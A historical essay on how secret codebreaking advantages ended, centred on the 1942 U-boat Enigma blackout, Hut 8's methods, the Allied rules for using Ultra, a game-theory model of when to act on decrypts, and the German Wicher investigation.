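# How secret codebreaking advantages were lost through cipher changes, leaks and spies

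## What a codebreaking advantage consists of and what it means to lose it

Governments and armed forces send many of their messages by radio and cable, where outsiders can record them, so they first put them into code or cipher. Codebreaking means recovering the original text without the sender's consent. A state has a codebreaking advantage when it can read a rival's protected messages without the rival knowing. No other source matches this for accuracy and usefulness, as the US Navy captain Esmond Smith wrote in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997). But the rival can end the advantage at any moment, even by accident, by changing how it protects its messages.

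Four episodes cover most of the ways these advantages have ended. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a new cipher machine, and British codebreakers could no longer follow the submarines for more than ten months. In 1948 the Soviet Union, which had a source inside the American codebreaking service, replaced every system the Americans were reading. The Americans called this loss Black Friday. From at least 1967 until the FBI broke it up in 1985, a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union the means of deciphering the navy's messages. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents that described the agency's methods.

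### From interception to use

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, shows how an intercepted signal could lead to a decision. The British gave the name Ultra to intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, and much of it came from Enigma, the German forces' cipher machine. Naval messages went through few steps. Radio stations took down the signals, and a section called Hut 8 solved them. *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, by the historian Erskine, describes how Hut 4 then translated them and sent the full text by teleprinter to the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre in London, where officers could steer a convoy round a group of U-boats. Army and air force messages needed more handling. According to a US Army unit history on the website Codes and Ciphers, Hut 3 sorted the solved messages by urgency, repaired garbled German text, translated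 it, added notes with the help of specialists and drafted signals to commands in the field or to the ministry concerned.

*Military Cryptanalytics, Part I* (Friedman and Callimahos, 1956), an NSA training text, divides solving an encrypted message into four steps: identify the language, then the general system, then the specific key, and finally reconstruct the original text.

A failure at any point on this route leaves the commander with nothing. A message that travels by courier or landline may never reach the interceptor, which is why Smith wanted the US government to consider officer couriers and fibre-optic lines for its most sensitive messages. Solved text is useless if nobody can translate it in time. Delivery can also fail if the recipients distrust the apparent source. Early in the war the British Secret Intelligence Service disguised Enigma results as reports from its agents, so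 that even Allied recipients would not guess where they came from. The armed services' intelligence staffs had no faith in those agents and, according to Codes and Ciphers' *Virtual Bletchley Park*, took little notice of the reports. Later, when recipients did trust Ultra, they could base an operation on it only if a plausible second source, such as an air patrol, gave them a cover story.

A side that can no longer read its enemy's traffic, the messages sent on a communications network, can still learn a good deal from outward features such as who calls whom, how often and from where. *The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas and colleagues, 2013) describes this work as a significant part of communications intelligence. Bletchley's own traffic analysts, in a section named Sixta, began as an aid to the codebreakers but also produced much valuable intelligence independently of them,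 according to the unit history on Codes and Ciphers. Still, a side that can't read the messages has lost its best source, and the enemy can disguise the outward features too. The Soviet Union did so in 1948, when its stations began to rotate their callsigns, frequencies and schedules, according to *On Watch*, the NSA's popular history for new employees.

### Ciphers, keys and cribs

A cipher is a rule for turning readable text (plain text) into something unreadable and back again. The rule may stay the same for years, but the sender and receiver also share a setting, called the key, which they replace on a schedule. *One-time pads* (2022), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's codebreaking agency, gives a small example. The sender numbers the alphabet from a = 01 to z = 26, so HELLO becomes 08051 21215. The sender then writes random digits underneath and adds column by column,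 keeping only the last digit of each sum, so that 5 + 8 gives 3.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text (HELLO) | 08051 | 21215 |
| Key | 50286 | 67473 |
| Cipher text | 58237 | 88688 |

ASD prints the first and last lines, and subtracting one from the other gives the key. The recipient, who holds the same key digits, subtracts them to recover HELLO.

This is a one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and is used only once. Nobody can break it if the pad is made and used correctly. In this example, the cipher text 58237 88688 also decrypts to ENEMY if the key is 53197 37363, and every other five-letter word has a key that would produce it. Since all keys are equally likely, the codebreaker has no reason to prefer one word to another. Reusing a key removes this protection. Anyone who correctly guesses that the message reads HELLO can subtract it from the cipher text to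 get the key. That key is useful only if the clerk has used the page again instead of burning it, in which case it also decrypts the next message.

Pads become impractical when many holders have to write to one another often. *Some Principles of Cryptographic Security*, by the British codebreaker John Tiltman, calls any cipher system a compromise between security and practicability. Pads can also be badly made. Germany's diplomats used them for their most secret messages until 1945, and their supplier printed the sheets from a frame of number wheels that advanced in a regular way between sheets. The supplier then shuffled the sheets, but American analysts worked out the printing order and by late 1944 had begun to solve current messages. *The GEE System-I*, which Tiltman introduced, credits the diagnosis entirely to the American analysts.

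Enigma instead used rotors that changed the substitution with every letter. *The 1944 Bletchley Park Cryptographic Dictionary* (Codes and Ciphers, 1944) defines the key for a given day as mainly the rotor order, the ring settings and the plugboard settings. The German navy chose three rotors from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible orders (8 × 7 × 6), compared with 60 for the army and air force.

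Hut 8 needed a crib to find the day's key. A crib is a stretch of guessed or known plain text that a codebreaker matches to an enciphered message. Cribs usually came from other messages that the codebreakers had already solved. German dockyards used a weaker hand cipher for vessels without Enigma, and when the same notice went out in both systems, the hand version supplied the crib. The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines purely to provoke such notices. Enigma could never turn a letter into itself, so an analyst could slide the crib along the message and reject any position where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the message. The dictionary on Codes and Ciphers calls such a match a crash. Bombes, which were high-speed key-finding machines, then searched for settings that fitted the crib, and Erskine writes that they were useless without cribs.

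### The two conditions

A codebreaking advantage lasts as long as the target keeps using the system and the codebreakers can still solve it. A routine change of key does not end the advantage, since codebreakers such as Hut 8 expected new keys and solved them afresh. But codebreakers can lose the ability to solve a system even while the target more or less keeps using it. On 10 March 1943 the U-boats kept their machine and cipher but adopted a new edition of the short codebook for weather reports, and Hut 8 lost the cribs it depended on.

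The target's ignorance helps maintain the first condition. Smith finds that the German navy and the US Navy, his two cases, both kept transmitting because they did not know anyone was reading their messages. Ignorance does not guarantee the condition, however, because a target that suspects nothing may still modernise its equipment. A suspicious target may also leave its ciphers in place. Smith judges that replacing the US Navy's cipher systems worldwide would have cost too much for the navy to do it without hard evidence.

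Readers have met the second condition by analysis, by theft and by rigging the equipment. Analysis means working out the system from intercepted messages and mathematics, as the Polish cryptanalyst Marian Rejewski did when he reconstructed the wiring of Enigma's first five rotors. Readers who steal the keys avoid that work. In rigging, the maker or seller of a cipher machine builds in a weakness known to the reader but not to the customer.

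These advantages end in different ways. A new cipher design can defeat an analyst overnight, but it does little against a thief who still has access. Smith points out that while Walker and his partner Jerry Whitworth were working inside naval communications, any new system would have gone straight to the Soviets. A rigged machine keeps leaking through every change of key until the customer replaces or repairs it. The categories also overlap. Hut 8 first read the main naval cipher without delay in June and July 1941, using keys that the British had seized from two German weather ships, and it learned enough in those two months to continue by analysis from August.

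### Dating and measuring a loss

The simplest loss to measure is a blackout, a period in which codebreakers can no longer read a system they used to read. Erskine dates the great U-boat blackout from 1 February to 13 December 1942, or 315 days, and the one that followed the new weather codebook from 10 to only 19 March 1943. Recovery can be patchy, so a single end date slightly overstates it. Hut 8 solved the U-boat cipher for 90 of the 112 days up to 30 June 1943.

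A permanent loss can be told from a long blackout only in hindsight. German analysts had considerable success against the Royal Navy's general fleet cipher early in the war, and they reconstructed the first month of the system that Tiltman designed to replace it. Then the British brought in a new codebook as well, and the German documents that the Allies later captured show no further messages read. The American loss of 1948 is harder to classify. NSA estimated that it took six years even to begin recovering what had been lost. It dated the change to a single day, 29 October, whereas *The Korean War (2005)* spreads the losses over several months.

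Long delays in decryption can be as damaging as a blackout, though they don't appear in a list of blackouts. Tiltman observes that some messages, such as those in field ciphers, need protection only until the information is of no use to an enemy. A U-boat's position goes stale within days. Some U-boat keys of July and August 1943 took up to 26 days to solve, so although Bletchley could break the cipher, it sometimes learned only where submarines had been three weeks earlier. It is therefore sensible to compare the time from transmission to delivery with the time for which the contents matter. Smith thinks that many of the messages in the Walker material were probably months old when the Soviets deciphered them, which made their tactical value questionable. In his view, the worst damage came from what they taught the Soviet navy about American technology and doctrine, which change slowly.

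Codebreakers can still work on recorded messages after a cipher change, because the new cipher protects only later ones. From 1939, at the US Army's direction, American cable companies collected copies of encrypted Soviet telegrams, which the army long assumed to be unbreakable. Smithsonian magazine's *How to Cipher Like a Soviet* (2018) describes how Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn words into numbers, then added key numbers from a one-time pad. But during the German advance on Moscow, the pads' manufacturer, under pressure, had printed about 35,000 pages in duplicate. American analysts found the repeats, removed the key and then had to rebuild the codebook. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an NSA account titled with the project's cover name, they read their first message in February 1946 and kept working on the telegrams of 1940 to 1948 until October 1980.

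American codebreakers read all or part of only about 3,000 of many thousands of messages, and Hatch (2022) notes in *Venona* that much of the text stayed unintelligible in the early stages. Still, the decrypts identified more than 200 people with connections to Soviet intelligence, and the cipher changes of 1948 could not protect telegrams already in American files.

### Precautionary and informed changes

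Every cipher change looks the same to codebreakers at first, because the messages simply stop making sense. A precautionary change is one that the target makes on schedule or on general suspicion, without knowing that anyone is reading the system. An informed change is one that the target makes after discovering that someone is. The new U-boat machine of 1942 was a precautionary change, while the Soviet changes of 1948 were informed.

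A country that knows its ciphers are being read probably changes them more thoroughly, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. In 1948 the Soviet Union withdrew every system that the Americans were reading and moved its high-level military networks to one-time pads. But the U-boats' new machine still matched the old one at a certain setting, and German operators used that setting for weather reports, which eventually allowed Hut 8 to read U-boat messages again.

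Even decades later, it can be hard to establish why a cipher was changed. In Smith's account, the British made an informed change, bringing in a better cipher after deducing that the Germans were reading their naval messages. Tiltman recalls only that the fleet cipher was heavily overloaded by early 1941. As the Bletchley dictionary on Codes and Ciphers defines "overloaded", this means that users had drawn on the same stretches of key too often for safety, which would have been reason enough for a precautionary change. The two men may have been referring to different replacement ciphers.

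The distinction affects any estimate of how long an advantage will last. Precautionary changes happen however well the codebreakers keep their secret, while an informed change happens only after a leak or a mistake. Nobody can predict the date of either, but a large enough set of similar secrets may show a typical rate of loss. That rate can be expressed as a half-life, the time after which half of the set would be lost.

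## Cipher changes made as a precaution: the U-boat Enigma blackout of 1942

When the German navy changed the U-boats' cipher in early 1942, it did not know that Hut 8 was reading the U-boats' messages. In its inquiries into Enigma's security, the navy never concluded that anyone had broken the machine, as the economist Oehlen notes in *Enigma* (2025). Yet the change stopped Hut 8 from reading the messages for more than ten months, largely because Hut 8 relied on a small weather codebook that the Germans replaced at about the same time.

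### How Hut 8 read the U-boats in 1941

In 1941 the Atlantic U-boats used the same cipher as surface ships in home waters, which Bletchley called Dolphin. Hut 8 needed time on a bombe to find a day's key, but very little was available. According to Erskine's *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (2008), Bletchley had five bombes in June 1941, and usually only one was free for naval work. Each run tested one rotor order and a bombe managed about 50 runs a day, so a single machine would have taken almost seven days to test all 336 orders.

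The mathematician Alan Turing devised a statistical shortcut called Banburismus. Analysts took pairs of messages from the same day with nearly the same starting position, slid one along the other and scored the letters that matched. From the scores they could work out which rotors were in the right-hand and middle slots, which cut the 336 possible rotor orders to between 3 and 60. The method ideally needed 400 messages a day, and it also needed the current tables German operators used to disguise each message's starting position. The Germans usually changed the rotor order only every second day, so on the second day a bombe with a crib could find the settings in under 20 minutes.

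Some cribs came from the dockyard cipher. The other main source was the weather reports that U-boats in the Atlantic sent to German forecasters. A U-boat's operator shortened each report with a weather codebook, so that Allied direction-finding stations had less time to locate the transmission, and then enciphered the result on Enigma. Ashore, the Germans deciphered the report and rebroadcast its data in a separate weather cipher, which Bletchley's meteorological section, Hut 10, had been reading since February 1941. In May 1941 the British took a copy of the weather codebook from the weather ship München. Hut 8 could then turn the rebroadcast data back into the code letters that the U-boat's operator had typed into his Enigma.

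Sale, in *Breaking Shark on the Short Weather Signals*, gives a worked example of such a crib, eleven letters long:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher text | K | Q | J | M | U | A | U | J | S | Z | L |
| Crib | Z | Y | R | Q | S | O | V | K | V | Q | M |

At any given position, Enigma's substitution worked in both directions, so if the machine turned S into U, it also turned U into S. Position 5 links S with U, position 7 links U with V, and position 9 links V with S, which closes a loop. The bombe searched for rotor settings at which all these links could hold at once. Sale tried more than 50 starting positions before he found an example this strong, and even this one would produce about ten possible answers for each rotor order. Real reports were even harder, because the Germans often got the code letters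 wrong or put them in the wrong order.

Hut 8 had already survived some changes to the system. At the end of November 1941 the German navy replaced the tables that Banburismus depended on. In early December Bletchley had to put all its working bombes, 12 out of 16, on the Dolphin key for a single day, 30 November. But the hut still had cribs, and on 26 December British forces raiding the Lofoten Islands captured the new tables from a patrol boat. The tables reached Hut 8 on 1 January 1942, and Banburismus resumed that month.

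### Three changes in twelve days

On 20 January 1942 the German navy brought in a second edition of the weather codebook, which deprived Hut 8 of its weather cribs. On 1 February the Atlantic and Mediterranean U-boats began using a new four-rotor Enigma machine, the M4, on their own cipher, which Bletchley called Shark. Because Shark had separate keys, solving Dolphin no longer gave Hut 8 the U-boats' settings. The M4 also multiplied the number of settings a bombe might have to test.

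In the older machine, current passed through three rotors to a fixed part called the reflector, which sent it back through them by another path. M4 replaced this reflector with a thinner one and an extra rotor, named beta. An operator could set beta to any of 26 positions, but it did not turn during a message and could not change places with the other rotors. The number of rotor orders therefore stayed at 336, whereas a machine that took any four of nine rotors would have had 3,024 (9 × 8 × 7 × 6). In effect, the Germans had gained a choice of 26 reflectors. With beta in its neutral position, M4 worked exactly like the old machine, so a U-boat could still exchange messages with stations that had only three-rotor machines.

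Hut 8 had worked out the wiring of the new rotor, beta, and its reflector by the end of 1941. Sale, in *The Doldrums Again*, attributes this to German blunders. On 17 December the U-boat command's radio station announced that a signal had been wrongly enciphered and repeated its contents. Less than two hours later, another message reported that the faulty signal could be deciphered with the fourth rotor at B instead of the neutral setting, A. Bletchley apparently had both the cipher text and the plain text of a message sent at a non-neutral setting weeks before M4 came into full use.

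Historians differ a little on what did the damage. Sale mainly blames the lack of four-rotor bombes and the shortage of three-rotor ones, while Erskine stresses the lack of cribs. The arithmetic shows why machine time mattered. With beta at neutral, a three-rotor bombe needed about 17 hours to test 60 rotor orders. If beta could be anywhere, the bombe had to repeat the work for each of the 26 positions:

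17 hours × 26 = 442 hours, or just over 18 days.

At the same speed, testing all 336 wheel orders would have taken about 95 hours with beta at neutral and about 2,475 hours, or 103 days, without that restriction. Banburismus could no longer shorten the list of wheel orders either. Erskine calculates that on M4 it would have needed about 7,800 messages a day (26 × 300), and no M4 cipher ever carried nearly that many.

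The twelve bombes working in December 1941 could have tested 60 rotor orders in about 37 hours, or all 336 in about nine days, if they had stopped work on army and air force keys. Bletchley might have set those keys aside to read the traffic of an occasional important day. But a bombe could not start without a crib, so the loss of the codebook seems to have mattered more than the shortage of machines. The end of the blackout supports Erskine's view, because Hut 8 broke the cipher again with a captured codebook and three-rotor bombes, about six months before the first four-rotor bombe entered service.

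### The codebooks from U-559

The quickest remedy would have been to raid a ship or station that held Shark material. The British had seized weather ships in 1941 to capture cipher material, but in 1942 they apparently decided that such a raid might alert the Germans and lead to the loss of Dolphin, which Hut 8 could still read. The codebreakers therefore had to wait for a lucky capture.

On 30 October 1942, British forces made the submarine U-559 surface near Port Said after a long attack. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, brought out the second edition of the weather codebook and a codebook for short signals. Fasson and Grazier went back for equipment, almost certainly a four-rotor Enigma, and drowned when the submarine suddenly sank. An Admiralty order had called for every effort to capture one, although Hut 8 already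 knew the wiring and did not need the machine.

The books took until 24 November to reach Hut 8, and nobody knows why. Even then, the hut made hundreds of bombe runs before it discovered that U-boats set beta to neutral when they sent weather reports. This discovery cut the work for 60 rotor orders from 442 hours to 17. All the day's messages shared one key, so once Hut 8 had recovered it from a weather report, the position of beta was the main extra unknown in the others. On 13 December Hut 8 sent the Admiralty the positions of more than twelve Atlantic U-boats, taken from weather signals of early December. Hugh Alexander, then head of the hut, later gave 7 November as the end of the blackout. Erskine regards this as an error and thinks Alexander probably meant the date of the earliest old messages the hut managed to read.

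### Why the next codebook change cost only nine days

The Germans replaced the weather codebook again on 10 March 1943, and Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might be unable to read U-boat messages for months. It then turned to the other codebook from U-559, which U-boats used to report convoys. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* gives the length of these reports as only 22 characters. Hut 8 had studied many earlier reports, and direction-finding stations helped it locate the U-boats and convoys, so its analysts could guess some of the letters and use them as very short cribs. U-boat operators set the beta rotor to neutral for these reports too. On 18 March, Hut 8 solved the messages of 16 March.

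Hut 8 recovered quickly in March 1943 because the Germans had replaced only the weather book. The hut had a second codebook that was still in force, and it knew about the neutral setting. In early 1942, a new codebook, cipher and machine had arrived together, and the hut had nothing to put in place of the weather cribs. In 1943 it probably also had plenty of reports to choose from. *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a study by the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group that was circulated internally in 1953, describes how every U-boat reported each time it found or lost a convoy, so that a long chase could produce scores of messages. If the German navy had replaced both books on 10 March, Hut 8 would probably have had to wait for another capture or for the four-rotor bombes.

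Bletchley still had trouble reading Shark. Some solutions came a week or more late, and the key for 2 June 1943 was not broken until 15 June 1945. On 1 July 1943 the Germans introduced an alternative fourth rotor, gamma, with its own reflector, and Hut 8 solved none of that month's messages until 19 July. The Allies had already captured both parts in North Africa, but nobody had sent them to Britain because people there thought Bletchley had every rotor it needed.

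The four-rotor bombes finally made breaking Shark routine. The first British ones entered service in June 1943 and the first American ones in August, and from September Bletchley generally broke Shark within 24 hours. By mid-November the US Navy had 50 bombes running, and at the end of the year it took over the work on Shark. According to the Operations Evaluation Group, the codebreakers had read within a day about a third of the U-boat messages in the navy's files for March to May 1943, and about three-quarters of those for mid-September 1943 to March 1944.

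### How much of the shipping loss the blackout explains

Allied shipping losses were very high during the blackout. Keegan, in *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007), counts 129 ships sunk in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August. Oehlen finds that the rate of sinkings rose two- to threefold after the cipher change, but warns against treating the change as the cause, since the United States had entered the war less than two months before it.

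American entry into the war gave the U-boats a new and easy target. Immediately after Pearl Harbor, the German submarine command turned from the Atlantic convoys to ships sailing alone along the US coast, with hardly any warships or aircraft to protect them. Keegan blames some of the losses on an American refusal to form convoys in the first six months of 1942. Figures from the Operations Evaluation Group imply that U-boats sank about 18 merchant ships for each submarine lost in the first nine months of 1942, compared with about 4 over the next nine. I think reading Shark would have helped less off the American coast than in mid-ocean, because naval Ultra was mainly used to steer convoys around U-boats, and the ships along the coast were not in convoys.

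The number of U-boats was also rising. Only about 20 were in the North Atlantic when Hut 8 began reading Dolphin messages promptly in the summer of 1941. By December 1942 the Germans had an average of 35 in the area the convoys crossed, and by March 1943, 70. A fleet growing at that rate would have sunk more ships even if Hut 8 had kept reading its messages.

The Germans were also reading British messages. Their naval codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, attacked Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British used for transatlantic communications until they replaced it in June 1943. Keegan writes that the B-Dienst read the cipher throughout 1942 and was solving 80 percent of the messages sent in it by December. To measure the effect, the Operations Evaluation Group examined 266 North Atlantic convoys that sailed between July 1942 and March 1944, leaving out the summer of 1943. It counted a decrypt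 as useful if the B-Dienst had solved the message within seven days. U-boats found 49 percent of the convoys on which they had useful decrypts and 26 percent of the others.

The same study allows a comparison between the second half of the blackout and the months after it. Its authors wanted to allow for the changing numbers of convoys and U-boats, so they estimated the area of sea that a U-boat effectively searched in a day:

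Q = (C × A) ÷ (N × T)

Here C is the number of convoys found, A the area of the region, N the average number of convoys in it and T the total number of days that all the U-boats spent searching. They also calculated the number of ships sunk per U-boat-day and convoy-day. The last two rows below show both rates relative to July to December 1942, which is set at 1.

| | July–December 1942 | January–May 1943 | September 1943–March 1944 |
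|---|---|---|---|
| Allied reading of Shark | None until mid-December | Partial, often late | Nearly complete and prompt |
| Convoys on which the Germans had useful decrypts | 37% | About 75% | Only 4 convoys |
| Area searched per U-boat per day (Q) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Sinking rate | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.15 |

After Hut 8 got back into Shark, U-boats became worse at finding convoys, but their sinking rate rose slightly. In March 1943, three months after the break, they sank 48 ships from North Atlantic convoys, up from 36 in February. German decrypts probably hid part of the Allied gain. Among convoys on which the Germans had no useful decrypts, Q, the measure of how well U-boats found convoys, fell from 2,450 to 1,400 square miles a day. The Operations Evaluation Group gives much of the credit to Allied decrypts, which let convoys avoid the U-boats, though bad weather in early 1943 may have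 contributed. The sinking rate collapsed only in the last period, when it fell much further than Q did. Most of that fall must therefore have come from what happened after U-boats found a convoy, when escorts and aircraft mattered more than routing. The group warned against crediting the collapse almost entirely to codebreaking.

Oehlen tries to avoid these problems by following individual U-boats. He collected 43,272 decrypts from December 1942 to the end of the war and compared U-boats whose positions appeared in them with others on patrol at the time. In the days after a decrypt revealed its position, a U-boat sank about 80 percent fewer merchant ships than it otherwise would have. Decrypts that contained no position had no such effect.

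Oehlen also uses the German practice of keeping the same rotor order for two days. In 1944 and 1945 the codebreakers found keys about eight hours sooner on even dates, because they already knew the rotor order, and U-boats hit 23 percent fewer ships on those dates. The Germans had fixed the schedule without regard to the fighting, so the difference is good evidence that faster codebreaking mattered. From his results on individual U-boats, Oehlen estimates that decrypts saved 421 ships between December 1942 and the end of the war, or 40 percent of the losses that would otherwise have occurred.

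This is stronger evidence than the monthly totals, but it is only sound if U-boats that reported their positions would otherwise have done as well as those that did not. A commander might have been more likely to send his position when he was about to refuel or go home. The 40 percent figure also cannot simply be applied to the blackout, because Oehlen's data begin as the blackout ended and so leave out the months when many of the victims were sailing alone off the American coast.

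Erskine's estimate for the first weeks after the break is much higher. He thinks Shark decrypts probably helped to save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943 alone. Oehlen's averages for the whole war work out at roughly 5,350 tons per ship sunk, so Erskine's range amounts to about 93 to 140 ships in two months. That would be between a fifth and a third of all the ships Oehlen thinks decrypts saved in two and a half years. Both estimates can be right only if much of the benefit came at the start.

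Any such figure depends on a guess about how many ships the U-boats would have sunk if the convoys had kept to their original routes. Erskine dismisses one estimate, that Ultra saved 1.5 to 2 million tons in the second half of 1941, as "over-simplistic", but his own range has similar problems. Winter storms made convoys harder to find, and the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942 had drawn some U-boats to the waters west of Gibraltar. The B-Dienst may also have been less of a threat for part of this time. Keegan writes that it could not read the British cipher from 15 December until February, but the Operations Evaluation Group found that the Germans had useful decrypts on more than 60 percent of convoys in January.

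Erskine also argues that without the books from U-559, Hut 8 could not have broken Shark before the four-rotor bombes arrived in June 1943, if then. He believes the Allies could not then have won control of the Atlantic before July 1943, and would probably have had to put off invading Europe until 1945. His claim about Hut 8 is persuasive, given what it lacked in 1942, but the delay to the invasion is much harder to establish. In May 1943 the Allies sank 34 U-boats around the North Atlantic convoys and lost 19 merchant ships. Of the 60 U-boats sunk there since February, surface ships had destroyed 27 and land-based aircraft 30. Decrypts helped to direct some of those attacks, but the ships and aircraft would have been there without them. Erskine accepts that the Allies would still have defeated the U-boats in the long run, but with more lives lost.

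## How use can expose the source, and why targets miss the signs

A decrypt is useful only if someone acts on it, but any action gives the enemy something to explain. When a convoy turned away from a waiting line of U-boats, or an aircraft appeared over a remote meeting point, German officers could ask how the Allies had known where to go. If this happened often enough, they might have replaced Enigma. The Allies therefore had to choose which decrypts to act on and how openly. The Germans had to decide whether a series of setbacks meant that someone was reading their messages.

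### The rules for Ultra

The British tried to limit how many people knew about Ultra and what the Germans could see of its effects. Only a handful of senior naval officers knew the source, according to Smith, and the British enciphered Ultra messages with one-time pads. In *Delusions of Intelligence*, the historian Ratcliff writes that the cover story for an operation could be a prisoner's interrogation or a direction-finding fix. She adds that the British attributed many Ultra reports to an invented agent called "Boniface".

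More people knew part of the secret than Smith's account suggests. In *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret NSA article, Meyer mentions 13,000 workers at two codebreaking centres. He thinks thousands of people in Britain, the United States and the war theatres knew the Allies were reading high-level German signals. Hardly any of them knew which networks were being read, by what method or with how much delay. A captured airman might have told the Germans that the Allies could read Enigma, but not how.

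Using decrypts to steer a convoy around a group of U-boats left little evidence, because the submarines saw only empty sea. Attacks were harder to disguise, though Meyer thinks the Allies covered most attacks on U-boats fairly well by having an aircraft sight the submarine first. The Allies could also find a target through messages sent to other vessels. Ratcliff describes the sinking of the Schorndorf, a German ship that sent few signals, none of which Bletchley solved. The Allies found her by reading the orders to two U-boats that were meant to support her, so a German check of the ship's own messages would have found no evidence of codebreaking.

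Refuelling at sea was the hardest case. U-boats met tanker submarines far from land, at positions fixed by radio, where an Allied patrol had few reasons to be unless the Allies were reading the messages. A longer version of Smith's article, which the U.S. Naval Institute published, quotes the naval writer John Winton's warning that too many sinkings at these meeting points might lead the Germans to change their ciphers or, worse, to distrust the Enigma machine itself. But each tanker kept several U-boats at sea, so sinking one cut several patrols short. British and American forces attacked the tankers in 1943, and Meyer concedes that they did not always arrange proper cover. When the Germans reviewed their meetings at sea, they noticed that for part of August 1943 Allied forces had turned up at every one.

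In March 1944 the Allies sank the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker Brake at another rendezvous, in the Indian Ocean. According to a Naval Submarine League digest of research by the historian Timothy Mulligan, some Allied officers feared that the Germans would now work out the source. The digest reports no basic change to the U-boat ciphers afterwards, but Meyer writes that the sinkings led the Germans to give each U-boat special settings. Both accounts can be right if the Germans changed the keys but kept the machine. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* (2014), a blog article about the German investigations, dates the individual keys to late 1944 and suggests that they ended a year of reliable decryption.

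If so, the Allies did lose some of their advantage through the attacks, but only after the U-boats had stopped sinking many ships. The risk was greater in August 1943, when, as described below, a German intelligence report stated outright that the Allies were reading the U-boats' orders.

### A model of when to act

In the best-known dispute about Ultra, the writer Anthony Cave Brown claimed that Britain let German bombers destroy Coventry in 1940 to protect the source, and the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn rejected the claim. The political scientist Axelrod (1979) cites the argument in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, which groups cracked codes with spies, double agents and new weapons. A government can use any of these to surprise an opponent, but doing so may reveal the method, so the government must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

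Axelrod illustrates this with a die. A player can take the payoff from the current roll or pay to keep waiting for a better one. Someone who accepts any roll makes $7 on average, and someone who holds out for a six loses $3. The best rule is to accept a three or more, which earns $8.25. (His figures fit a game that pays $3 per spot and charges $3.50 per roll.)

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to attacks on computer systems. These often rely on a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not repaired. The same mathematics applies to decrypts. In each period, say a year, the holder sees how much is at stake and acts only if the stake reaches a threshold, T. A source that the holder uses survives to the next year with probability S, which Axelrod and Iliev call stealth. A source left unused survives with probability P,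 or persistence. A gain next year is worth only w times as much as the same gain now. If q is the chance that the stake reaches T, and G is the average stake when it does, the value of the source is

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers years in which the holder acts, takes the gain and may still have the source afterwards. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = qG ÷ (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

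Suppose the stake is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and w is 0.9. With a threshold of 3, four of the six stakes qualify, so q is 4/6 and G is 4.5. If P is 0.9 and S is 0.5, then V = 3 ÷ (0.19 + 0.24) = 6.98. The table shows V for every threshold under three sets of assumptions, with the best threshold for each in bold.

| Threshold (T) | P = 0.9, S = 0.5 | P = 0.9, S = 0.1 | P = 0.5, S = 0.1 |
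|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 4.22 | **3.92** |
| 3 | **6.98** | 4.48 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 6.76 | **4.55** | 3.42 |
| 5 | 5.91 | 4.26 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.23 | 1.64 |

When use is more likely to expose the source, the holder should wait for a bigger occasion, so the best threshold rises from 3 to 4 as S falls from 0.5 to 0.1. When the source may well disappear anyway, saving it gains less, so the threshold drops to 2 as P falls to 0.5. Codebreakers who expect the enemy to bring in a new machine next year should therefore use their decrypts more freely now. Small errors in the threshold matter little in this example, since choosing 2 or 4 instead of 3 in the first column loses less than 4 percent of the value.

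Rare but very large stakes justify waiting longer. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with P at 0.9 and S at 0.5, the holder does best to wait for a stake of at least 16.

The best policy can also shorten the source's life. If P is 0.9, a source that nobody uses lasts ten years on average. Under the best rule in the first column, its chance of surviving any given year is 0.63 (4/6 × 0.5 + 2/6 × 0.9), so it lasts less than three years on average. A codebreaking advantage that lasts a long time may therefore have belonged to someone too cautious to get much out of it.

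The model gives every use of codebreaking the same chance of exposure, although routing a convoy is much safer than attacking a tanker, and cover stories are meant to raise S. It also treats each use as a separate risk, whereas a suspicious enemy can review many incidents together. It is unclear how a wartime commander would have estimated S or P.

Axelrod and Iliev judged the parameters of their own cases after the event, which makes it easy to fit their model to them. To explain why China's army used its computer espionage tools when stakes were fairly low, they suggest that it may have expected the tools to become useless soon or careless targets not to notice. They do find one decision that their model does not justify. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute over a trawler captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but importing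 countries then invested in other suppliers, and China could not use the same threat again.

Axelrod and Iliev also use the model to warn targets against judging their vulnerability by what happens in quiet times, when an opponent who is saving a source for high stakes will give few signs of having it.

### The Wicher case, 1939–1940

The Germans had strong evidence that Enigma was vulnerable soon after they invaded Poland. Meyer describes how army and high command codebreakers learned that the Poles had been reading Enigma messages for several years before the war. They called the case Wicher, after the Polish project. Captured papers included decrypts of German messages, and salary records showed unusually high pay for two mathematics students from Posen. Polish prisoners confirmed that they had broken Enigma, but the Germans never got an explanation of how.

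The investigators found a weakness in German procedure. Operators enciphered each message's starting position twice, which could sometimes let a codebreaker recover the key. Exploiting this would have taken a special machine or a long job on punch-card equipment. The Poles had built such special machines, but the investigators doubted that they had gone to so much trouble. The Germans tightened the procedure in early 1940, increased the number of plugboard connections from six to ten pairs, and did not pursue the matter further.

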